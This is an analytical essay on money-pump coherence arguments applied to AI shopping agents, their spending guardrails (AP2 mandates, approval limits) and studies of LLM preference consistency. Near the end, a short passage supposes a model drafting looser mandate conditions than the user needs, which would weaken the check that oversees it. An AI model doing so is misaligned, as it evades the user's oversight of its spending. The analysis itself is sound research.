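# An AI agent and its external guardrails as one decision-maker in coherence arguments

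## Money pumps, coherence arguments and agents that spend under rules

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the chooser, that leaves the chooser with a sure loss. Philosophers use money pumps to argue that certain patterns of preference are irrational. Some writers on AI use them to predict that capable AI systems will come to act as if they maximize expected utility, because a system that did anything else would keep losing money or other resources to anyone who spotted the flaw. Both are called coherence arguments, and preferences are coherent if they satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.

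These arguments treat the chooser as a single entity. An AI agent that buys things for people in late 2026 usually combines a trained model that proposes purchases with external rules (a spending limit, a list of permitted shops, a request for the owner's approval) that allow or block each one. A seller deals with the model and the rules together, which makes the prediction harder to apply.

### Three trades, three dollars

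An agent holds plan A for its principal, the person or organisation whose money it spends. It will pay $1 to switch from A to B, $1 to switch from B to C, and $1 to switch from C to A. A seller who learns this offers the three switches in that order. After the third trade, the agent is back at A and has spent $3, and the seller can start again.

The principal values A at $50, B at $52 and C at $51. Only the switch from A to B was worthwhile, since it added $2 of value for $1, a net gain of $1. The switches from B to C and from C to A each cost $1 and lost another $1 of value, so together they lost $4. The net loss over all three switches is the same $3.

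The agent prefers plan B to plan A, C to B, and A to C, where "prefers" means only that it is disposed to choose one over the other. Because these preferences are cyclic, no function u can assign numbers to the plans so that the preferred plan in each pair gets the higher number. Such a function would need u(B) > u(A), u(C) > u(B) and u(A) > u(C), so u(A) would have to be greater than itself.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book-length defence of this style of reasoning, opens with a dean offering an academic three contracts that trade rank against salary. The academic pays the dean $20 for each swap and, after three swaps, has the original offer again and $60 less.

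An obvious reply is that the victim should have foreseen the loss. Gustafsson takes this reply seriously and builds it into the definition of a money-pump argument, which has to work on someone who knows the whole sequence of offers in advance, because losing to a better-informed opponent need not be a sign of irrationality. The simple pump fails this test. Suppose the agent knows that all three switches are coming and reasons backward from the last. Once it held C, it would pay to go back to A. Accepting C therefore means ending up with A and less money, and the agent would rather stay at B. So it buys B for $1 and stops there, which suits the principal fairly well in this case.

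A different sequence of offers, the upfront money pump, works even against an agent that foresees the later offers. In the running example, the seller first asks for $1 to leave the agent with A and end the dealings. If the agent refuses, the seller offers to swap A for C at no charge, and if it refuses again, to swap A for B, also at no charge. The agent works backward. It would accept B at the last offer, so refusing C means getting B. It prefers C to B, so it would accept C. Refusing the opening demand therefore means getting C, and the agent prefers A less a dollar to C. So it pays $1 for a plan it already held, although it could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson shows that if adding a penny to some of the options does not disturb the cycle, the seller can lengthen the sequence until the agent pays more than $1,000,000.

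The simple pump is probably the more pressing worry for shopping agents. It works on any agent that judges each offer as if no other would follow, which Gustafsson calls myopic choice. A seller who exploits this habit by knowing more than the agent costs the principal $3, even though the exploitation proves nothing about rationality.

### From four axioms to a prediction about AI

The cycle is one way of being incoherent. Expected utility theory rules out several others, and the argument about AI needs all of them. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, gives the four axioms, which apply to prospects, that is, to probability distributions over outcomes:

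- *Completeness*: for any two prospects, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble that gives X with some probability, and Z otherwise, to the same gamble with Y in place of X.

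A representation theorem is a mathematical result that turns these four restrictions into a single description of the chooser. Any agent that satisfies the axioms behaves as if it had a credence function Cr, which assigns a degree of belief to each state of the world s, and a utility function U, which assigns a number to the outcome of each act a in each state, and as if it always picked the act with the highest

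EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(a, s), summed over all states s.

"As if" means that nothing inside the agent has to store U or calculate the sum. Bales adopts this weaker reading because the aim is to predict what a system will do, not to describe how it works. The theorem also puts no limit on what U rewards.

The argument then rests on three premises, which Bales labels as follows:

1. *Exploitability.* An exploitability argument can defend each axiom: for every way of violating one, some series of trades leads the violator to a guaranteed loss.
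2. *Avoidance.* Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least roughly as capable as humans across cognitive tasks, will not be exploitable in this way.
3. *Informativeness.* Knowing that such a system behaves as if it maximizes expected utility helps people make useful predictions about its actions.

Exploitability and avoidance together entail that advanced AI will satisfy all four axioms, and the representation theorem then implies that its choices can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Informativeness is included because a correct model of a system's choices is of little use if it fits whatever the system might do. The case for avoidance is economic: developers will work hard to make advanced systems competent, and since exploitability makes a system less competent, that work will tend to remove it. The argument goes back to Stephen Omohundro in 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky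 later developed it.

Bales does not think it succeeds in this form, because nobody has produced a real money pump for continuity. The closest example is an agent so averse to some bad outcome that it will pay a penny to avoid any risk of it, whether the risk is 10%, 0.01% or smaller still. That looks odd, but the penny buys a real reduction in risk, so it is not a guaranteed loss, and a designer might even want an AI system to behave that way. Gustafsson agrees that the argument for continuity falls just short of a money pump, but finds the arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence compelling. Elliott Thornley goes further and objects that no theorem shows that incoherent agents must lose anything.

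The dispute over continuity does not affect the running example. Its cycle violates transitivity, the condition for which money pumps are most convincing, and a naive agent with that cycle loses $3. If avoidance holds anywhere, it should hold here, so one would expect somebody to fix the problem.

### Who would do the fixing

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, writes that coherence arguments will not "fly in from the platonic realm and reshape irrational creatures." Incentives could, and Grace names three routes by which they might act. The agent may have reason to reform its own preferences. The processes that produce the agent, whether deliberate design or selection for success, may favour more coherent versions. Coherent agents may also outcompete incoherent ones. Any such incentive or selection effect that makes a system less exploitable over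 time counts as coherence pressure.

The routes work quite differently in the example of the three plans. In self-reform, the agent notices that it has spent $3 for nothing and stops wanting one of the switches. If its makers fix the problem, a developer finds the cycle through testing or a customer's complaint and retrains the model. Under competition, nobody needs to notice the cycle. A rival agent without it saves its customers $3 each time round, and customers gradually move to the rival.

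Grace's illustration is a shopping agent too. Assistant-Bot agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the $5 membership gave. An observer could always explain this away, for example by supposing that the bot prefers prices with more prime factors. Rohin Shah had argued on this basis that coherence implies nothing about behaviour, since any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Grace answers that an observer's explanation does not remove a conflict within the bot. If the mechanisms that produce the bot's choices favour money over nothing, and the bot is giving money away for nothing, those mechanisms give it a reason to change. The bot's makers and users, who also prefer money to nothing, have a similar reason to change it.

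Grace leaves open how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and examines only the self-reform route in detail, expecting the other two to behave much the same. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still make inconsistent choices in well-known puzzles about gambles. Current language models also make inconsistent choices, so the pressure has not yet made them fully coherent.

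All three routes start from an actual or foreseen loss, and the rules around spending agents exist to remove losses. Without the loss, the agent has less to regret, the developer has fewer complaints to answer, and the rival has no $3 advantage.

### The rules in use

One detailed public example is the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, an open standard for purchases by AI agents. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. AP2 is built around mandates, which are cryptographically signed records of what the user has authorized. The merchant receives a checkout mandate covering what the agent may buy, while the companies that supply and process the card details receive a payment mandate covering the payment.

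If the user is present, the user sees the finished basket and signs for it. If not, the user signs an "open" mandate in advance that lists conditions for the purchase, and the agent later signs the particular purchase with its own key. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. Whoever receives the mandates must then check that the purchase meets the conditions. AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker and requires deterministic code for this check, even at a company that otherwise lets a language model handle its communications. The shopping agent's arguments for a purchase therefore can't change the result, and a purchase that fails the check gets an error receipt instead of a payment.

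The conditions are simple. The table lists the main kinds, with sample values from AP2's *Payment Mandate* or, for basket items, from the wider documentation.

| Rule | What the check compares | Sample value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount range | This payment against a minimum and a maximum | $10.00 to $100.50 |
| Budget | This payment plus all earlier ones under the mandate against a total | $1,000 |
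| Recurrence | Time since the last payment, and the number of payments so far | Monthly, at most 12 times |
| Allowed payees | The payee against a list | One named merchant |
| Execution date | The payment date against a window | 31 March to 30 April 2026 |
| Line items | The basket against acceptable items and quantities | One red or blue style of shoe, one kind of sock |

Human approval is the other common rule. Under AP2, a merchant unsure whether a purchase meets the user's conditions can return an error that brings the user back to confirm it. Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) announced Agent Profiles, which give each AI assistant its own profile inside a customer's account. The customer can require approval for every purchase or let the agent buy alone up to a limit such as $50, $100 or $200, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches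 tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). Walmart likened the arrangement to adding an authorised user to a credit card. Claude Duet, a background agent that Anthropic previewed on the same day, makes online purchases only with the user's approval. Businesses often let payments below a threshold go through automatically and send larger ones to a human reviewer, as Cross reports in *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (2026).

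The card networks are building the same controls into their own systems. Visa offers developers a platform with network-level controls and purchase instructions that the consumer approves. The consumer must normally set up a passkey, a login credential tied to a device, before an agent can create such an instruction. PYMNTS reported in *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents 'Intelligent Commerce' Superpowers* that users can preset dollar limits, merchant categories or real-time approval prompts, which load directly into Visa's network. Mastercard has released an open specification, Verifiable Intent, for recording what a consumer authorized an agent to do.

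AP2's designers list concerns about whether the user really gave the agent authority, whether a request reflects what the user wanted or a model's hallucination, and who pays when something goes wrong. Cyclic preferences did not motivate the design. The checks' inputs reflect these concerns. They include amounts, dates, payees and item names, but not what the agent already holds or what the new item is worth to the principal. Budget and recurrence rules do depend on the past, but only on how much the agent spent, when, and how often. Anyone can define a new kind of condition by specifying its data and the procedure for evaluating it, so a rule that used holdings or values is possible, but the standard set doesn't include one.

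### Two candidates for the chooser

All the rules outside the model make up the *constraint layer*, and the model and its constraint layer together make up the *composite*. The composite should be judged by the trades that go through. If a rule blocks every switch from C back to A, the model still has cyclic preferences and still proposes all three trades. But the seller can execute only two of them and never gets the agent back to A to start another round.

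Bales's version of the argument seems to apply to the composite, because it defines preferences by how a system would choose, regardless of what goes on inside, and the only choices a seller can observe are the trades that go through. Grace's version seems to apply to the model, because there coherence depends on the preferences a system really has, and behaviour that looks fine from outside can hide a conflict that still creates pressure for change. Yet Grace also considers a user who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and whose AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, and remarks that "the pair of you together could have done better," which treats the user and AI as one system that loses money. It is therefore unclear which system the coherence argument is about if the rules stop the loss.

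## How consistent the choices of current language models are

The constraint layer can stop bad trades only if the model proposes them. Four studies from 2026 measured how consistently language models choose. Two found that a stable ranking describes the choices well, and two found contradictions that no single ranking or set of values can explain. The studies tested different things, which explains most of the apparent conflict. A model can rank options in a steady order and still be inconsistent about how much better one is than another, or change its answer when someone rewords the question.

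### The order of preference

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas or one cockroach. Each list had 136 to 168 outcomes, which were either policies or lives saved, with the lives described by religion, nationality or species. They gave each outcome a score, with a wider gap between two scores meaning a higher chance that the model would choose the higher-scored outcome, and held back 5% of the pairs for testing. The scores predicted an average of 94.4% of choices on the held-back pairs, and at least 88.9% for every model and list. The choices also passed transitivity checks.

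Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that models' choices about money were similarly consistent. Twelve models chose between investment portfolios with a stated expected return and risk. When one portfolio had both the higher return and the lower risk, every model favoured it. To test transitivity, the researchers used sets of three portfolios where two of a model's choices implied the third. Four models scored 100%, and the lowest score was 85.7%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

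Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether one ranking plus random error could explain how often seven models with downloadable weights give each answer. The models compared jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. Answers from a single ranking with independent noise would satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it must pick A over C at least as often as the larger of those two frequencies. The researchers rejected this for nearly all combinations of model and task, and for all of them once they held the wording and the order of the options fixed. One violation was a cycle in which GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive,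 the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

A model can fail this test without having a cycle in its choices. Suppose it picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C only 70% of the time. One ranking with independent noise can't produce the 70%, but the order A, B, C still predicts the most common answer for every pair. So a single ranking can predict a model's choices well even when it is the wrong explanation for them. High average accuracy is also weak evidence of accuracy on near-ties, because many pairs on a long list are easy (1,000 lives against one). The three plans in the running example, worth $50, $52 and $51, are near-ties.

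Even if a model has a good ranking of outcomes, it may not work towards the ones it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman had the same models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them which outcome a sponsor would fund if their entry won. Judges who didn't know the prize preferred the entry written for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries written under an explicit instruction to try hard won 76.8% of the time, so the models could write better and the judges could tell. Bigger gaps in score between outcomes made no reliable difference, nor did letting the models reason before writing essays. Zhou and Ackerman call this a utility–behaviour gap. It matters a good deal to anyone who wants to infer a model's goals from its choices, but less to a seller, since a purchase is itself a choice between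 options.

### Amounts of money

A shopping agent also has to judge how much a switch is worth. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a short description of a user's preferences about flights, apartments and hotels. They asked the models for the most the user would pay for an item, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another. If a model worked from one set of dollar values, its answers to the two questions would agree after allowing for the listed prices.

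The answers didn't agree with one another. The researchers asked each question 15 times, averaged the answers, and looked for the set of values that best reproduced all the averages. The table gives the typical remaining error as a percentage of price.

| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% |
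| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% |

The hotel questions had a different structure, which may fully explain the gap between hotels and the rest. In 2.1% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model, the two kinds of question favoured opposite offers by more than sampling error could explain.

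Inconsistent amounts can cost an agent money even when it ranks its options consistently. Suppose another agent ranks plan C above B and B above A. It will pay $4 to switch from A to B and $4 to switch from B to C, but it will accept $5 to go from C back to A. A seller who takes it round this loop gains $3. The agent's preferences over plans and money together form a cycle, even though its ranking of the plans alone does not. Ford and colleagues show that a single set of values can account for the stated differences only if the amounts around every such loop cancel out. They tested some loops by comparing the amount a model stated directly with the sum of the amounts it stated along an indirect path, with no money changing hands. The mismatch exceeded sampling error in 6.2% of these comparisons for Qwen 3.6 27B and in 68.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, although the mismatches were usually smaller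 than those between the two kinds of question.

### Labels, positions and extra options

Buchanan and Foster also offered each model two identical portfolios, labeled A and B. An indifferent model should choose each equally often. On a scale where 1 means an even split and 0 means the model always chose the same label, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4 31B scored 0.000, and Llama 3.1 8B had the highest score, 0.836. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others should not change the odds between those two, but it did. On this test, where 1 means no effect, scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B.

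The researchers calculated the high transitivity scores after cancelling out the label effect, by showing each pair both ways round and averaging the answers. A seller usually decides how the options are presented and has no reason to cancel out the effect. When a model is choosing among options it values almost equally, a seller who always puts the next switch in the favoured position might lead it through a cycle of trades, even if its averaged choices contain no cycle. The researchers didn't test this, and it would work only if the label effect outweighed the fee. A language model that approves purchases could have the same weakness.

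Those models answered with a single token, roughly one word, without reasoning first. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that models that reason before answering consistently complied better with the four axioms of expected utility theory. Shopping agents that reason before they buy may therefore do better than Buchanan and Foster's figures suggest. In Tak and colleagues' tests, prompts that induced an emotion such as fear modestly lowered compliance.

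### Random errors and stable cycles

A model might rank the three plans as the principal does, B first, then C, then A, but get one offer in ten wrong at random. Suppose a seller offers it the switches from A to B, B to C and C to A once each. The model accepts the good switch with probability 0.9 and each bad one with probability 0.1, so it accepts all three with probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.9%. A model with a stable cycle accepts all three every time, so a trading partner can exploit it repeatedly with the same offers and knows in advance that they will work.

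Random errors can still do harm if the seller can repeat a refused offer without penalty. The seller then waits for the mistakes, and needs about 21 offers per round instead of three. Asking the model several times and taking the most common answer is an easy remedy for random errors, but it doesn't remove a stable inconsistency. Ford and colleagues built their tests around this distinction, and all six models showed discrepancies that averaging would not remove.

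### Measuring what a seller could extract

The money pump index, which Echenique and colleagues proposed in 2011, measures how much money a shopper could lose through inconsistent purchases, as a share of spending. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, gives an example that can be summarized in four totals. On one occasion a shopper buys basket X for $11 when basket Y would have cost $8. On another, after prices have changed, the shopper buys Y for $9 when X would have cost $7. Each time, the shopper chooses the more expensive basket, which is the one they rejected the other time.

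Buying X when Y was $3 cheaper implies that an upgrade from Y to X was worth at least $3 to the shopper. The later purchase implies that the reverse upgrade was worth at least $2. Someone who sold the shopper both upgrades could collect $5, and the shopper would still end up with the baskets they chose. The index divides that by total spending:

MPI = [(11 − 8) + (9 − 7)] / (11 + 9) = 5/20 = 25%.

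A longer cycle adds one such difference to the numerator and one purchase to the denominator. If a shopper's record contains many cycles, researchers take the mean or median over all of them. An exact calculation is impractical for large records, so Kader estimates the result by sampling. In the running example, the numerator is $3 per round, but the plans have no list prices, so we can't calculate a percentage.

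The index is calculated as if every purchase reflected a settled preference, so a cycle caused by one random slip counts as much as a stable cycle of the same size. To use it on a language model, one would need to repeat the purchases at the same prices and see which cycles recur.

### Goldstein's argument that exploitation is unavoidable

The prediction that advanced AI will become coherent depends on Bales's avoidance premise, that such systems will not be exploitable. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Goldstein argues that any system built on next-word prediction will be exploitable. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, then outputs either the most likely word or one drawn at random according to those probabilities. Goldstein assumes that the model's probabilities are semantically coherent, meaning that its answers to related questions all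 derive from one set of probabilities over what the answers mean. Goldstein also assumes that the model is uncertain, so it spreads its probability over several rankings of the options.

The table adapts Goldstein's example to the three plans.

| Ranking, best first | Probability | B over A? | C over B? | A over C? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C, B, A | 0.4 | yes | yes | no |
| B, A, C | 0.2 | yes | no | yes |
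| A, C, B | 0.2 | no | yes | yes |
| A, B, C | 0.2 | no | no | yes |
| Total probability of "yes" | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Every ranking is consistent, but the most likely answers are B over A, C over B and A over C, which form the cycle that costs the agent $3. Majority voting can produce the same kind of cycle among voters who are each consistent. If the model instead samples its answers at random, it accepts all three switches with probability 0.6³, or about 22%. Asking each question many times and taking the most common answer corrects random error, but here it would make the cycle almost certain.

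Chawla and colleagues' results give this mechanism some support. For many models and tasks, a mixture of several consistent rankings predicted the answers better than one ranking did. Two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's rankings of US cities by population, with a combined weight of 41%, placed Denver third, while its dominant ranking placed Denver 41st. But a mixture doesn't have to produce a cycle, because if one ranking has more than half the probability, the most likely answer always follows it. Chawla and colleagues also found that a single ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B on every task except jokes.

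Buchanan and Foster's experiment is close to the situation Goldstein describes, because next-word predictors answered separate questions in one word. Four of the twelve models showed no cycles. This doesn't refute Goldstein, since a finite test can't rule out a cycle elsewhere, but it suggests that a seller may have to search for a cycle and that "guaranteed" is too strong for any particular set of options.

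The willingness-to-pay results count against semantic coherence. Suppose a model were unsure of the user's dollar values but drew all its answers from one coherent set of probabilities. Its individual answers would conflict, but their averages would not, because the average difference between two values equals the difference between their averages. Ford and colleagues tested the averages and found that they conflicted. At least some of the inconsistency in current models therefore seems to have a source other than the one in Goldstein's argument, though the principal can lose money from either source.

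Goldstein grants that a model can avoid being exploited within a single conversation, because its earlier answers are part of its input. A model that has already paid to move from A to B and from B to C can therefore refuse to pay to return to A. Buchanan and Foster, like Ford and colleagues, asked every question in a new conversation, so their figures apply best to an agent that meets each offer with no record of the earlier ones. A seller dealing with an agent that keeps a record only within each conversation would do better to spread the three offers over separate conversations.

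## When a model and its rules count as one decision-maker

A seller who finds a cycle in a model's preferences still has to get the trades past the constraint layer. At each step the seller makes an offer, o. Let h be the history so far: earlier offers, proposals, verdicts and executed trades, including what the agent now holds. The model M reads both and proposes an action, p = M(h, o). The constraint layer L turns the proposal into the action that takes effect, L(h, o, p). The composite's policy π is the two steps in sequence:

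π(h, o) = L(h, o, M(h, o)).

If the model answers at random, so does the composite, and its probability of executing a given action is the total probability of the proposals that L turns into that action. Most spending rules either let the proposal through or stop the trade.

Safety researchers call a layer of this kind a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes one that passes safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones, using the learner's next choice if the learner supplies a ranking. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, distinguish shields that remove options before the controller chooses from shields that act on its proposal. Researchers who study training use the term "modified-action decision process" for a setting where something overrides the learner's actions. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, apply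 the idea to language models that use software tools. Their system executes a proposed tool call only if a fixed set of policies allows it. It adds the call and the verdict to the history that the model reads next, so the model can find out what the rules block.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) states that a shield and an agent together form "a new agent". This definition applies to any filter, so it can't show that the new agent is coherent.

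Under the rule that blocks every switch from C to A, an agent that judges each offer separately completes only the first two of the seller's three trades. The principal then has a $51 plan and has spent $2, for a net of $49, $1 less than at the start. A model that ranks C above B and B above A would respond to the three offers in the same way without any rule. Whether these two systems are equally coherent depends on what coherence is supposed to describe.

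### Judging by executed trades

A trading partner can take money from the composite only through completed trades, which is a good reason to judge the composite by those trades alone. Bales points out that exploitable preferences do harm only if somebody knows about them, wants to exploit them and can carry out the trades. Immunity to purely hypothetical exploitation therefore has no value. The rule against switching from C to A makes the exploitation hypothetical, so the cyclic model and its rule together pass this criterion.

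However, resistance to pumping is a weaker property than acting like a single optimizer. Suppose a partner will pay the agent 50 cents to swap A for C, and another 50 cents to swap C back for A. Taking both offers would leave the agent with A and an extra dollar, but the composite takes neither. The model turns down the swap to C because it would pay $1 to swap C for A, and the rule blocks the swap back. A chooser with a fixed value for each plan would accept at least one offer, since refusing both would require A to be worth over 50 cents more than C and C to be worth over 50 cents more than A. Where the composite ends up also depends on the order of the offers. If the seller offers C directly, the agent stays at A, but if the seller offers B first, it ends up at C.

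Similarly, nobody can money-pump a market whose traders are each consistent and accept only deals that suit them. But such a market may pass up two deals that would together leave every trader better off, because each deal on its own hurts somebody. The same goes for a committee whose members each hold a veto. Whether the market accepts a deal can also depend on which trader owns what, and an outsider who sees only the totals can't know that.

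One reply is that capable traders would capture such gains by taking both deals and compensating whoever lost on one of them, so a market of competent participants should end up acting like an optimizer after all. This may be right about capable traders, but it requires parties who want the gain and can bargain over it. A spending rule does neither, so the composite will keep passing up the dollar until somebody changes the rule or the model.

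*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a stricter test that still uses only behaviour. A group counts as one agent if we can predict its behaviour, even after someone intervenes on its parts, by assuming that its joint actions are rational and goal-directed. The paper's simplest example is an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The actor picks actions that the critic scores highly, and the critic learns to predict the reward. Neither part directly maximizes the reward, but the whole system behaves like one agent that does.

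How well the single-agent view works depends on how the parts combine. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that voted on pollution levels, and then shifted the citizens' preferences. Under median voting, treating each country as one agent cut the prediction error by 88.6% compared with assuming no change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the single-agent view did 9.3% worse than that assumption. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a whole can't be an agent in any informative sense if none of its parts adjusts its policy to changes elsewhere in the system. A frozen model behind fixed rules seems to fit that description, though a system that includes the people who retrain the model or rewrite the rules might not.

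### Judging by what goes on inside

Grace uses two parked cars, each with a couple inside, to illustrate the pressure that a hidden conflict creates. One couple is enjoying the time together. The other couple is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple will probably settle the argument and drive off, so the difference inside predicts a difference in how the couples will behave later.

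The two systems that never trade C for A are a bit like the two cars. The model that ranks C first has no conflict to resolve, while the cyclic model keeps proposing a trade that the rule keeps blocking. The comparison is imperfect because both partners in the second car want something and a spending rule doesn't. Grace also requires that the system or its creator have some way of noticing the incoherence, caring about it and making changes. A model with fixed weights and no memory between conversations has little capacity for this. Its operator has more, but with the rule in place sees a single $1 loss instead of a $3 loss every round.

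This criterion is also the hardest to apply. Grace admits it is unclear when an internal process counts as a preference, and suggests it might depend on whether the process tends to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. That standard is demanding for language models, whose choices can change with the label on an option. The trades a model proposes are better evidence of its preferences than the trades the composite executes, but they are not conclusive.

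### Judging the principal and the agent as a pair

Grace's case of the red ball bought on a Tuesday suggests counting the principal as part of the decision-maker too. The AI and the person may each be coherent. The AI may just value red balls more on Tuesdays, in which case it has no internal reason to change. But together they have paid $15 for something the person didn't think was worth $13, which gives the person or the AI's makers a reason to alter the AI.

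The cyclic model behind its rule fails this test, even though nobody can pump it for money. The principal ends up with a net $49 and would have had $51 if the agent had bought B and stopped. This test is the closest to what the principal cares about, but it also needs the most information. Applying it requires knowing what each plan is worth to the principal, and AP2's standard conditions don't contain those values.

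### Rules that somebody can remove

Suppose that tomorrow morning the operator can delete the rule against switching from C to A. Judged by executed trades, the composite is safe today but loses $3 a round tomorrow if the rule is deleted, even though the model hasn't changed. On the stricter test of Jørgensen and colleagues, deleting the rule is an intervention, and the description "prefers C to A" fails to predict what happens next. Their framework lets the analyst choose which interventions to consider, so it is reasonable to treat the composite as one agent while the rule is secure, but not when somebody is likely to remove it. Looking inside the model gives the same answer on both days, which makes it the better guide here. The composite does badly on both days, and worse on the second.

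Some rules expire. AP2 recommends that an open mandate, which lets the agent buy while the user is away, last only as long as the agent needs to finish its task. When the mandate expires, the agent loses its permission to spend along with its limits, so it doesn't become free to trade. But the next mandate may set different conditions, so the composite may change from one errand to the next.

### Rules that the model can predict

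A model that knows the rules may propose different trades because of them. M then depends on L, so changing the rules changes both halves of the composite. This can make things worse for the principal.

Without the rule, an agent that foresees all three switches and reasons backward buys B and stops. With the rule, it could switch from B to C and stay there, and it would do so because it prefers C to B. Buying B would therefore leave it with C. It prefers A to C, so it refuses the first offer.

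| Agent | Rule against C to A | Ends with | Spent | Net value to principal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judges each offer alone | No | A | $3 | $47 after one round |
| Judges each offer alone | Yes | C | $2 | $49 |
| Reasons backward | No | B | $1 | $51 |
| Reasons backward | Yes | A | $0 | $50 |

The rule saves the principal $2 if the agent is myopic and costs the principal $1 if the agent looks ahead. In the last row, the agent never proposes the forbidden switch, so the log of blocked trades is empty, and the executed trades look like those of an agent content with plan A. An observer would need to know the agent's preferences to detect the cycle and the principal's values to detect the $1 loss.

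Under AP2 the model may help write the rules as well as predict them. The shopping agent assembles the contents of the mandate, and the user then approves them on a "trusted surface", an interface that can't use a language model for any of its work. The model could in principle draft looser conditions than the user needs, and the user's review is the main thing that keeps the constraint layer independent of the model.

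### Rules built into the payment network

The composite view works best for rules that neither the model nor its operator can get around. Under AP2, the company that supplies the payment credential must check the payment conditions before releasing it, and so must any card network involved. If the operator replaces the model, the seller will still face the same checks. Zhang and colleagues similarly assume that no action in their system has an outside effect unless it has first passed the check.

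AP2 falls somewhat short of this for a money pump. The merchant checks the basket and also profits from the pump, so a rule about which plan may replace which would be safer as a payment condition than as a basket condition. A merchant who ignored a basket condition would at least leave signed records that the user could rely on in a dispute. Payment checks also miss swaps that cost nothing, such as two of the three offers in the upfront money pump.

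The model keeps its cyclic preferences and may act on them wherever it trades outside the network. The pair can still lose, because the network has no information that the principal values B most.

What a seller can extract should be judged from the executed trades, provided that the rules stay in place and every trade passes through them. These trades are a poor basis for predicting what the model would do under other rules, which requires knowing something about the model's own preferences.

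### Coherent parts and incoherent wholes

Treating a model and its rules as one chooser doesn't make them coherent, and an incoherent chooser may survive for a long time. Bales gives the example of company boards, where majority votes can cycle even when every member is consistent. Many boards still vote by majority despite fierce competition. Bales infers that such cycles do little harm in practice, or that the benefits of majority voting outweigh the harm, but treats this only as suggestive evidence. I think the evidence is even weaker for shopping agents, though this rests on my guess about how boards work and Bales doesn't argue it.

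 A board largely controls its own agenda, whereas a shopping agent takes offers from strangers, who choose the order.

Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, measured a related failure in systems that split a question among several language models. This failure involves probabilities rather than preferences, but it also leads to a sure loss. If one component gives a Republican win a probability of 0.6 and another gives a Democratic win 0.6, each answer is fine by itself. But an agent that bets on both pays $1.20 for two tickets, only one of which can pay out $1.

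Kotawala's compositional residual measures how far the combined answers are from making sense. Let q be the list of probabilities after each component has made its own answers consistent, and let Π(q) be the nearest list that satisfies every constraint, including those that link different components. The residual is the straight-line distance between them:

ε* = ‖q − Π(q)‖.

If one of the two parties in the election example must win, the nearest consistent answers are 0.5 and 0.5, so ε* = √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. Kotawala proves that consistent components guarantee a consistent whole, whatever their answers, only if no constraint links one component's questions to another's.

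The main experiment randomly assigned the questions in 1,876 groups to four mid-sized models. The residual was above zero in 94% of groups where exactly one of several outcomes had to happen, 66% of groups that paired a claim with its negation, 43% of groups about "A or B", and 33% of groups about "A and B". With stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the residual was above zero in 97.8% of the one-outcome groups, although the average residual fell from 0.118 to 0.072.

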